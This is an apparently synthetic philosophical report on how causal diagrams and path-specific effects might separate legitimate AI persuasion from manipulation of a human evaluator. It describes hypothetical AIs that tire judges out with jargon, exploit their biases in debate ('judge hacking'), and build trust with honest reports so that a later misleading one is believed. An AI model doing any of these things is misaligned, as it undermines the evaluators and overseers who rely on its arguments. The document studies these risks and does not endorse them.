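# Philosophical accounts of manipulation as causal criteria for AI persuasion

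## Manipulation, persuasion and causal diagrams

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons the person can assess, while coercion forces the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and exaggeration among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these varied tactics have in common. The disagreement now matters to people who build AI systems, because these systems communicate with people and often learn from their responses.

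Suppose a judge must decide whether a piece of software is safe to release, but did not write it and has no time to test it. An AI system argues that the software is safe and earns a reward if the judge agrees. The judge might agree because the argument set out which failures the developers had tested for, and the judge followed it and found that it held up. The judge might also agree because the argument ran to forty pages of confident jargon and the judge, tired and a little embarrassed, gave in. The AI gets the same reward in both cases, so training it on the judge's verdicts reinforces both kinds of argument equally. This is why we need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The judge is an example of an evaluator, the human whose judgment an AI addresses and whose verdict affects its reward.

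Real evaluators are fallible in this position. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at that point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both, and plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Explanations can even make people's judgments worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants accepted more of an AI's answers as correct after seeing its reasoning or an explanation, although the AI was right only half the time. Neither result establishes manipulation, since an honest explanation of a wrong answer can mislead a careful reader.

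Measuring how much an AI model changes people's minds does not show whether it manipulated them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured changes in belief and behavior after a conversation with an AI model, in studies with 10,101 people. They called this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a change of belief may come from manipulative and legitimate cues together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

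Part of the trouble is that the definitions differ. On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's capacity to reason. On another it is covert influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. On a third it is influence that someone intends and that leaves the target worse off. (Legislators have leaned towards harm: Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.)

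All of these accounts sound causal, since "bypasses", "influence" and "leaves worse off" describe causes and effects. But one can talk of routes and bypasses without having a particular route in mind, whereas building a causal model requires specifying the routes. Once modelled, an account might turn out to be a path condition, meaning a requirement on which causal paths carry the effect of the AI's message to the evaluator's verdict. It might instead be a causal condition on something else, such as how the message came about, or not a causal condition at all.

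### Causal models with an agent in them

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes. Most of this literature uses the version in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this version, each function also takes a random term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The random terms are independent of one another, and no variable affects itself, either directly or through other variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's graph.

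An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other functions as they are. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Giving the judge a strong coffee is roughly an intervention on the judge's fatigue. Fatigue no longer depends on the length of the argument, but it still affects the verdict in the same way.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a structural causal model by marking some nodes as the agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it acts to maximize. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. A decision node has no function that sets its value until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Once the policy is fixed, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions are defined as usual.

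Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, decades before researchers in AI safety used them to predict what an AI system would do. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first joining Pearl's causal models to game theory, in diagrams with several agents. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues introduced the use of causal influence diagrams to compare whole schemes for safe AI. They concede that the utility in these diagrams is partly a fiction, because a system receives no reward once its training has ended. But the system still behaves as if it were pursuing the reward from its training, so the diagram still helps to predict what it will do.

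### The judge's diagram

The software example needs eight variables.

| Variable | What it stands for | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The facts about the software | None in the diagram |
| A | The AI's message (its decision) | T, which the AI can observe |
| E | The judge's grasp and weighing of the reasons | A |
| F | The judge's non-reasons state: mood, fatigue, response to tone | A |
| W | The judge's awareness of the influence | A |
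| J | The verdict | E, F and W |
| U | The AI's reward (its utility) | J |
| Y | The consequences of releasing or withholding the software | T and J |

The reasons path runs A → E → J: the message affects the verdict through what the judge understands and how the judge weighs it. A non-reasons path is any path from message to verdict that avoids that weighing, and A → F → J is the main one. W mostly works differently. A judge who notices that a soothing tone is having an effect can discount it, so awareness changes how much F counts towards the verdict. A variable that changes the strength of an effect in this way, without having to lie on the path that carries it, is a moderator. (W also depends on the message, because some messages disguise their own tone better than others. Strictly, then, A → W → J is a non-reasons path too.)

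The diagram simplifies a good deal. A judge who grasps a real danger may well feel alarm, which would call for an arrow from E to F. Someone else might split E into twenty separate inferences. Everitt and colleagues let modellers choose how finely to divide the variables, but require that there be a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second.

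In this simple version, the facts about the software can affect the AI's reward only through the AI's message. The judge reads only the message, and although the consequences depend on the facts, no arrow runs from Y to U. Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, review a criterion that classes such an observation as "nonrequisite", which means that the agent can do just as well without it. The AI can therefore argue optimally before this judge without looking at the software. If the judge could run a few tests, there would be an arrow from T to E, and the facts could start to matter to the AI.

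### Two AIs before one judge

Debate is meant to supply that connection without asking the judge to do the testing. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human, with the reward going to whichever convinces the human. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of debate, a question leads to a series of statements by each system, the statements lead to the human's judgment, and the judgment determines both rewards. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that debate requires a multi-agent diagram because an ordinary influence diagram represents only one decision-maker, and each debater has to take the other's choices into account.

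The software example fits with small changes. A becomes two sets of messages, one for each AI, and U becomes two rewards, with the judge's verdict J determining which one is given. The debate diagram goes directly from statements to judgment, and E, F and W add the steps in between. If the opponent's message depends on the facts, T, a second path runs from T through that message to the judge's grasp of the reasons and on to the first AI's reward. For example, an AI that claims the software is safe does worse if its opponent can point to the bug.

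Whether this works depends on how much of the verdict goes through E. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates over detective stories. Rewriting one side's argument to exploit a bias moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges, though it too warns of "judge hacking", in which an AI learns to exploit a judge's biases. Not all of the 8.6 points should be attributed to the non-reasons path. Some rewritten arguments were wordier, and these also contained an extra supporting reason. Others contained logical fallacies, which arguably affect the verdict through the judge's reasoning. The shift is an effect of A on J, and dividing it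 between the paths requires a further concept.

### The effect along one path

A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a cause changes but only chosen paths transmit that change. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) defines the term and gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. The headaches lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it caused no headaches. Setting everyone's headache to zero gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those. The manufacturer needs to remove only the drug's influence on headaches. Similarly, asking what an argument would have done without tiring the judge is different from asking what it would have done to a fully rested judge, because the judge may have arrived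 tired.

To switch off influences in a model, pick a reference value x\* for the cause and the set of arrows g along which the change may travel. Then rewrite every function so that it receives new values along the arrows in g and, along all other arrows, the values that would have held under x\*:

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\ pa_i^*(\bar g),\ u\big)$$

Here pa stands for the direct causes ("parents") of a variable, ḡ for the arrows outside g, and u for the random terms, in effect this particular judge on this particular day. The path-specific effect of x on an outcome Y is the total effect TE, the plain difference that x makes compared with x\*, in the rewritten model:

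$$SE_g(x, x^*; Y, u)_M = TE(x, x^*; Y, u)_{M_g^*}$$

Pearl's Y is any outcome at all. For the reasons path the outcome is the verdict J, and the effect of a message a compared with a reference message a\* comes to

$$SE_g(a, a^*; J, u) = f_J\big(E_a(u),\ F_{a^*}(u),\ W_{a^*}(u),\ u_J\big) - J_{a^*}(u)$$

In words: let the judge understand and weigh everything in the real message, but keep the mood, fatigue and awareness that the reference message would have produced, and see whether the verdict differs from the one that the reference message would have got. (Estimating this from data is another matter and takes strong assumptions.)

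Suppose the judge approves the software when E + (1 − W) × F is at least 6. The reference message is a bare list of test results, which gives E = 2 and F = 0. The AI's full argument gives E = 5 and F = 3. The judge notices nothing in either case, so W = 0. Replacing the list with the argument raises the score from 2 to 8, so the argument's total effect is to change the verdict from rejection to approval. If the argument acts only along the reasons path, the score is 5 + 0 = 5, and if it acts only along the path through F, the score is 2 + 3 = 5. Both scores are below 6, so both path-specific effects are zero, even though the argument changed the verdict. If the threshold were 5, either path would be enough by itself, and each effect would equal the total effect.

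So the effects along different paths need not add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects do add up in linear models, but a yes-or-no verdict with a threshold is not linear, so it may be impossible to say what share of the effect was persuasion. The example also shows how the moderator can change the verdict. With the threshold back at 6, if the judge had been aware of the tone, W would have been 1, the score 5, and the verdict a rejection, although the argument and its tone were the same.

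### What the AI gains by influencing

Path-specific effects describe what a message does to the judge. A companion concept describes what the AI stands to gain. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable would change its utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had used a broader notion, the "intervention incentive", which covers anything the agent would like to be able to set. An AI would do better before a judge who arrived in a good mood, for example, though its message cannot bring that about. Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, narrowed the idea to variables within the agent's reach. In the judge's notation, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*,

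$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_a} \mid pa^A\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid pa^A\big]$$

The right-hand side is the reward the AI expects from its optimal policy, given what it observes. The left-hand side is the reward it would expect if X alone took the value that message a would give it and everything else stayed as it is under the optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues note that this is Pearl's indirect effect of the decision on the utility through X.

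They also proved that the graph alone determines where such an incentive can arise. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if tone doesn't affect this judge, the AI gains nothing by adjusting it. The criterion is still in use. *MONA* (2025), for example, applies it to show that an AI trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all later states of its environment, whereas MONA training limits the incentive to the immediate state.

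In the judge's diagram the criterion picks out E, F, W and J. It leaves out T, which the message cannot change, and Y, from which no path leads to the reward. The AI therefore has no incentive to harm anyone by getting bad software released, and any such harm is a by-product of winning the verdict. A more awkward result for the criterion is that it treats E and F alike. The AI has the same kind of reason to improve the judge's understanding as to wear the judge down, and which it does will depend on which is easier. An incentive to influence the evaluator is therefore no sign of manipulation, since an honest advocate has one too. An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain.

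### The fixed-message test

Accounts of manipulation mix facts about the target with facts about the influencer, and it is not always obvious which facts determine whether a case counts as manipulation. To help separate them, this report introduces a simple test that none of the works above proposes. The test is to hold the message and the evaluator fixed, change only the sender, and see whether the account still classifies the case in the same way. If the classification changes, the fact about the sender that changed it is not a condition on the paths into the evaluator.

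Setting A to a particular message replaces the AI's policy with a constant, so E, F, W and J depend only on that message and the random terms. Two senders with quite different policies therefore produce the same understanding, fatigue and verdict when A is set to the same message. Every path-specific effect of the message, measured against the same reference message, is also the same. If an account still classifies only one of the two cases as manipulation, its classification must depend on something upstream of A.

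Suppose an AI that is rewarded for agreement chose the wording of the forty-page argument because long documents tire people out. Now suppose instead that an AI that is rewarded only when the verdict is correct happened to write the same forty pages, word for word. The judge does not know which AI wrote the argument and ends up equally tired in both cases. It may well be that only the first AI manipulated the judge, but if so, the difference lies in how each AI came to write the argument, since the effect on the judge is the same.

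The test requires holding fixed both the judge's beliefs about the sender and the reference message a\*, along with everything else. The beliefs must stay fixed because they are part of the judge. A line such as "the author profits if you agree" at the top of the page is part of the message, so adding it could change W and the verdict. If a\* is defined as whatever the sender would otherwise have said, changing the sender also changes the comparison, and the measured effects can change even though nothing in the judge has.

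The test can also show that an account is not purely a path condition, but passing the test does not show that it is one. Consider a rule that calls the AI's argument manipulative whenever the software is in fact unsafe. This rule passes because changing the sender doesn't change its result. But the result depends only on T and A, so it would be the same for a judge who checked every step as for one who stopped reading partway through.

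## Bypassing reason as a condition on paths

People often say that manipulation "bypasses" reason, meaning that it changes what someone thinks or does without going through their rational deliberation. Of all the accounts of manipulation, this bypassing account sounds most like a claim about causal routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for its appeal. Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so it seems natural that it should work by leaving reasoning out. And most people would call an influence manipulative when it plainly does so.

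The usual example is subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of food and drink at a cinema by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second at a time. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* retells the story but notes that it was a hoax and that studies of subliminal stimuli have had mixed results. Several countries banned the practice anyway. Conditioning is a more everyday example. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If these stories were true, the cinema audience and Skinner would have been influenced without weighing reasons for what they did.

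Cave also gives the account its most exact form. He distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things they consciously favor, from their unconscious motives, and calls acting on the unconscious ones motive manipulation. In one of his examples, someone grudgingly agrees to see a play, then gets out of it halfway there by triggering a companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* defines bypassing as changing another person's motives by means other than fostering beliefs that, if true, would give that person a reason for the change.

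Cave admits that this standard is narrow. A lie doesn't bypass rationality in his sense, because it works by creating a belief that would be a reason if true. Getting someone to give a real consideration far too much weight doesn't count either. Cave never claimed that all manipulation bypasses rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who speak of bypassing often leave it unclear whether they are defining manipulation or only making a claim about it. Still, as a definition, it fits the judge's diagram with very little adjustment.

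### The translation

In that diagram, the bypassing account becomes: a message manipulates the judge to the extent that its effect on the verdict J runs outside E, the weighing of reasons. The main route outside E is the one through F, the judge's mood, fatigue and response to tone. (Awareness, W, offers another. Suppose for now that the real message and the reference message leave W the same.)

Let p(E, F) be the probability that the judge agrees, given the values of E and F. As before, a is the real message, a\* is the reference message, and a subscript shows which message fixed the variable's value. There are then two natural measures of the effect outside E:

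$$N_{\text{alone}} = p(E_{a^*}, F_a) - p(E_{a^*}, F_{a^*})$$

$$N_{\text{added}} = p(E_a, F_a) - p(E_a, F_{a^*})$$

N-alone is the effect that the tone and the tiredness would have on a judge who had only the reference message's reasons. N-added is the effect they have in addition to that of the real message's reasons.

Both measures pass the fixed-message test. Neither formula includes how the sender chose the message a, so the forty-page argument scores the same whether the AI chose it to tire the judge out or stumbled on the same wording. Both also avoid the fault in the rule under which every argument for unsafe software was manipulative. If the message and the software stay the same but the tired judge is replaced by someone who checks every step and doesn't react to tone, both measures drop to zero. They depend on how the particular judge processes the message, as a path condition requires.

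Under this condition, an AI that exhausts the judge by accident manipulates just as much as one that does so on purpose, and many people will think this is wrong. A pair of cases in Blumenthal-Barby's *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012) seems to support them. Two doctors each show a patient the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery. One humbly thinks the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who responds only to fear. Blumenthal-Barby finds only the second doctor's conduct ethically problematic, although the mechanism of influence is the same.

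In the story, however, the patients sense what their doctors think of them, and the objection rests on the damage this does to the relationship. Because a sneer is part of the message, the two doctors send different messages, and a path condition can treat them differently. If neither patient could sense what their doctor thought, the condition would have to treat the doctors alike.

### When the paths work together

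A variable is "active" if it has the value the real message gives it and "inactive" if it has the value the reference message gives it. Suppose the judge's probability of agreeing is as follows:

| Reasons (E) | Mood, fatigue and tone (F) | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.4 |
| Active | Active | 0.9 |

The message raises agreement from 0.2 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.7. The reasons alone add 0.3 and the tone alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the two act together.

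For the same judge and message, the order of comparison determines whether the leftover is credited to the reasons or the tone. If we add the reasons first, agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and adding the tone then raises it to 0.9. The reasons contribute 0.3 and the tone 0.4, so most of the effect counts as manipulation. If we add the tone first, agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and adding the reasons then raises it to 0.9. The tone now contributes 0.2 and the reasons 0.5, so most of the effect counts as persuasion.

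Epidemiologists often face this problem when they divide an effect between pathways, such as the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure through body weight and through the liver. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that choosing between the two ways of splitting an effect amounts to assigning the interaction to one path or the other, and that the choice is often "somewhat arbitrary". Averaging over the orders would give 0.4 for the reasons and 0.3 for the tone here. Daniel and colleagues propose such averages but know of no intuitive interpretation for them when there are two or more intermediate variables.

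Another option is to leave the interaction as a separate item. Gao, Li and Luo (2022) do this in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. Their formula for the interaction between two intermediate variables, in the judge's notation, is

$$p(E_a, F_a) - p(E_{a^*}, F_a) - p(E_a, F_{a^*}) + p(E_{a^*}, F_{a^*}) = 0.9 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2$$

Gao and colleagues read this quantity as the effect that runs through both variables. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, similarly urge researchers to treat an interaction between a cause and its intermediate variable as information rather than a nuisance. This accounts for the effect accurately, but it doesn't establish whether the 0.2 is persuasion or manipulation.

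The answer depends partly on what "how much of this was manipulation?" means. It could mean how much agreement would fall if the soothing tone were removed from the AI's full message. This is N-added, which is 0.4, and it is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to remove the tone. The question could also mean how much effect the tone could have without any new reasons. This is N-alone, which is 0.2.

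A deeper difficulty is that very different processes in the judge could produce the four probabilities in the table. Perhaps a friendly tone keeps the judge reading to the end, so that the judge considers good arguments properly. The leftover then looks like a service to persuasion. But it looks like manipulation if forty pages of jargon leave the judge too tired to look for gaps, so that the arguments seem better than they are.

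To represent either story properly, the diagram needs an arrow from F to E. Part of the tone's effect then runs A → F → E → J, which is a reasons path because it passes through the judge's weighing of reasons. That seems right for the friendly tone but wrong for the exhaustion. The extra arrow also adds ways to divide the total effect among the paths. Daniel and colleagues count 24 ways to divide it among the four possible paths when one intermediate variable affects another.

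### How much bypassing is enough?

The phrase "to the extent that" makes manipulation a matter of degree. A yes-or-no classification requires a threshold for how much of the effect must run outside E.

On the strictest view, an influence bypasses reason only if it bypasses the target's reason entirely. Subliminal messages (if they worked), hypnosis and conditioning would count, but hardly anything else would. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that none of the everyday tactics on its list completely bypasses the target's capacity for deliberation. Suppose the AI tells the judge how many weekends the developers gave up and how crushed they will be if the release slips, and the judge thinks this over, feels guilty and agrees. Or suppose the AI remarks that only an experienced reviewer would see why the test results are sufficient, and the judge, flattered, reads the results more charitably.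 In both cases the judge deliberates. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative even when targets are well aware of what is influencing them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists guilt-tripping and flattery among the ways an assistant might put emotional pressure on its user, and discusses them together with the bypassing of rational deliberation, though any bypassing in these cases would be only partial.

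A strict rule would also be too easy to satisfy. If the reasons alone raised agreement from 0.2 to 0.21, and flattery and fatigue produced the rest of the increase, E would still have contributed, so the message would not count as manipulative. An AI trained under such a rule could use any other tactics as long as it included one decent argument.

On the loose reading, any effect outside E counts as manipulation. This covers guilt trips and flattery, but also much that seems harmless. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets influence smokers through fear and salience, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, citing Blumenthal-Barby, such images are not obviously manipulative even when they impart no new information. Dressing well for an interview is not obviously manipulative either, although it gives an employer almost no evidence of what the candidate is usually like. Someone who appeals to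 the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and this too can work more by feeling than by fact. An AI that presents its test results in a clean, readable table may slightly improve the judge's mood, which the loose reading would count as a small amount of manipulation.

Sunstein (2016) takes a position between these extremes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defining a statement as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" the listener's ability to think a choice through. This fits ordinary judgments better than either extreme, but using it as a criterion for AI systems requires a numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and the example shows that no threshold is enough on its own. Suppose at least half of a message's effect must come through E. The reasons account for 43% of the effect if they are counted first, so the message fails, but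 71% if the tone is counted first, so it passes.

One could keep the loose reading but drop the implication that such influence is wrong. Blumenthal-Barby does roughly this, replacing "manipulation" with the neutral term "nonargumentative influence". It covers influence that bypasses reasoning, such as defaults and framing, and influence that pushes against reasoning, such as social pressure. Whether a particular influence is acceptable then depends on whether it burdens people's options, whether they know about it and would endorse it, and what they can reasonably expect from the person influencing them. Blumenthal-Barby thinks the cigarette pictures probably do well by these criteria, partly because most people would accept them and partly because they counter the nonargumentative influence of cigarette advertising. This seems a sensible way to judge the pictures, but it means the path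 only identifies cases that need a closer look and no longer serves as a test of what is objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly objects that morally neutral definitions in general leave open what separates the immoral cases from the rest.

### Emotions that respond to reasons

A defender of the bypassing account might say that the trouble comes from treating every emotion as non-rational. Fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, and a judge who realizes that a bug could wipe a hospital's records ought to be alarmed. *Visual Gut Punch*, a law article about graphic product warnings, similarly argues that a warning can both inform and express a value, and that it doesn't bypass reason simply because it appeals to emotion.

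Adding an arrow from E to F lets the diagram accommodate some of this. Alarm that comes from understanding the bug then travels A → E → F → J, and it belongs to the reasons path because it passes through the judge's weighing of reasons. Only alarm that comes directly from the message, for instance from red capital letters, stays outside the reasons path.

Many legitimate appeals to emotion run in the opposite direction, with the emotion prompting the reasoning. A smoker who has known the statistics for years sees the photograph, feels afraid, and because of the fear finally takes the statistics seriously. A structural causal model of this kind can't have arrows in both directions between E and F, so the modeler would have to split the emotion into two variables, fear before thinking and fear after it. That is easy, but once fear before thinking has an arrow into E, honest warnings and scaremongering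 can work through the same path.

The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which Noggle discusses, shows what a condition on paths leaves out. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a paradigm of political manipulation, though Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If Goldwater really had been likely to start a nuclear war, fear would have been the right response, and the advertisement would look much more like a warning. The two cases differ in whether the fear fits the facts, though the path from the advertisement to the vote might be the same in both.

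So the modeler has to decide which emotions are fitting before assigning them to E or to F, because the diagram doesn't show which ones are. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point without diagrams. If some appeals to emotion count as rational persuasion, we need to know which ones, and that is close to the question bypassing was supposed to answer.

Requiring that the judge would not have been alarmed if the software had been sound would make fit causal as well, but the account would then no longer be purely a condition on paths into the judge. The judge sees only the message, so whether the alarm would have been absent depends on what the AI would have written about sound software, which is a fact about the AI's policy. Suppose one AI sends an alarming page only when there is danger, and another sends the same page every time. When there is danger, both send identical text, but the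 judge's alarm tracks the facts only with the first AI. The requirement therefore fails the fixed-message test.

### Dividing up the evaluator's mind

Emotion is one of several places where the boundary of E could be drawn differently. A judge might think, "Whoever wrote this clearly knows the field, so it's probably right." This could count as weighing a reason, since expertise is evidence and nobody has time to check everything. But the judge may be reacting only to confident jargon.

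In the numerical example, suppose that E included this impression of expertise, and that checking the test results alone would have raised agreement only from 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose also that the impression and the tone together, without the checking, would have raised it to 0.6. If the modeler moves the impression from E to F, the separate effect of the reasons falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the separate effect of everything else rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The interaction stays at 0.2 and the total at 0.7. This regrouping alone makes a message that looked mainly persuasive look mainly manipulative.

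The rules of causal modeling don't prevent this. They determine which arrows a diagram needs once the variables have been chosen, and both versions of the diagram could be correct under these rules. Blumenthal-Barby finds a similar problem in the case of a physician who describes an operation by its survival rate. A patient might object to the wording if told that the physician chose it to make consent more likely, but accept it if told that the physician wanted to avoid frightening the patient and thought the surgery suited the patient's values. Blumenthal-Barby concludes that whether an influence threatens autonomy may depend on how, and in how much detail, we describe it.

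This worry has practical consequences for AI, since a system that had to respect a boundary around E would need some representation of E. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* looks for a notion of manipulation that would survive both attempts to game it and "ontological crises", in which an AI's basic categories for understanding the world change. It starts by observing that people's intuitive notion of manipulation is closely connected to their intuitions about free will. If so, there may be no natural boundary in the brain for the AI to find.

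Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion so that evidence succeeds only if it withstands the target's rational scrutiny. This suggests another test for what belongs in E, which is to keep only the inferences that the judge would stand by after examining them. The impression of expertise would stay if the judge, on reflection, still thought it good evidence. But this test depends on what would happen under a further intervention, in which the judge stops to scrutinize, rather than on which path the influence took. A sound argument can pass the test even if the judge accepted it without any scrutiny.

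### Central and peripheral routes

Modelers can draw the boundary where they like, so it would help to have one that psychologists drew for their own reasons. The obvious candidate is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people scrutinize the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or apparent expertise. The central route closely resembles A → E → J, and the peripheral route A → F → J.

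The model also offers a way to tell the routes apart. In an experiment published in 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a case for requiring a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and the researchers attributed the message either to an expert body or to a high school class. When students believed the exam might affect them, the quality of the arguments mattered most. When they believed it was ten years away, the source mattered more. So one can test whether E is active by weakening the arguments and seeing whether the verdict changes.

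The model's vocabulary is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes emotional framing as working through "affective or peripheral cues" rather than the merits of an argument. But the model is disputed among psychologists. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that there is a single process, in which cues and arguments are both evidence that people may examine more or less carefully. In 2016 the replication project Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce a related finding, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu reproduced it the following year with a procedure they considered a better test. It would be rash to treat the two routes as established, separate mechanisms in the mind.

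Even if the model is correct, it doesn't supply the boundary that the bypassing account needs. Petty and Cacioppo held that one variable can play several roles. A good mood may serve as a simple cue, but it may also change how much people think or bias the thoughts they have. A speaker's expertise may be a shortcut for a hurried judge and evidence for a careful one. The modeler therefore can't permanently assign mood to F or expertise to E, and would have to reassign them for each judge. The routes also differ in how much people think, which is separate from whether their thinking leads them well. An AI can select true facts to mislead a judge who processes every one of them through the central route.

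## Manipulation that works through the evaluator's reasoning

An AI that misleads a careful judge with well-chosen true facts relies on the judge's reasoning rather than bypassing it, because a judge who stopped thinking halfway through would never reach the intended conclusion. This is the main objection to the bypassing account. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, illustrates it with an invented election. Jones, a presidential candidate, is very skeptical that God exists but quotes Scripture at his rallies to attract religious conservatives. They infer that Jones is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, yet his plan works only because they can draw the inference.

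In the judge's diagram, this kind of influence runs A → E → J. Both measures of the effect outside E would be zero, so the bypassing account would classify Jones's speeches as persuasion.

Gorin considers the reply that manipulation either bypasses or subverts reason, and finds a counterexample to each meaning of "subvert" he tries. One meaning is that the manipulator actively interferes with the target's thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. This leaves out a doctor who says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, because the doctor only exploits a bias the patient already has. Another meaning is that the manipulator stops people's reasoning from serving their own ends. In Gorin's counterexample, a man is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the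 best arguments for atheism, hoping he will end his life, yet the man's reasoning works perfectly well by his own standards.

Gorin gives a counterexample to the last possibility, that manipulation steers people away from what they have reason to think or do. Someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To build trust, the schemer gives the victim only sound arguments and sensible advice until then, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. The victim was right to trust the schemer throughout, but would still feel manipulated after reading about the plan in the schemer's diary. An AI could do something similar by reporting accurately on fifty minor releases so that the judge will trust its report on the fifty-first.

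Even if the first fifty reports were honest persuasion and only the plan behind them was objectionable, as some people will say, the election case shows that manipulation can work through reasoning. Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) makes this part of the definition of manipulation. In the passages the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons in order to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. The target may do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

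### Bad reasons and faulty states

If the effect runs through E, the fault may lie in the reasons the judge receives. Claudia Mills proposed in *Politics and Manipulation* (1995) that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. An AI does this if it cites an impressive test score that it knows has nothing to do with safety. But Mills also says that manipulators choose reasons for their effectiveness, not their quality. Gorin points out that these two claims can conflict, because someone who cares only about effectiveness will use good reasons whenever they work better. Manipulators may also offer no reasons at all. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, gives the example of someone who bakes cookies before a house viewing because the smell makes buyers keener.

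Noggle's account covers more cases because it defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. According to *Manipulative Actions*, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. Iago does this to Othello by insinuation, until Othello treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence that Desdemona is unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Noggle's account with other "trickery" accounts, in which deception is one of several ways to get someone into a faulty state of mind.

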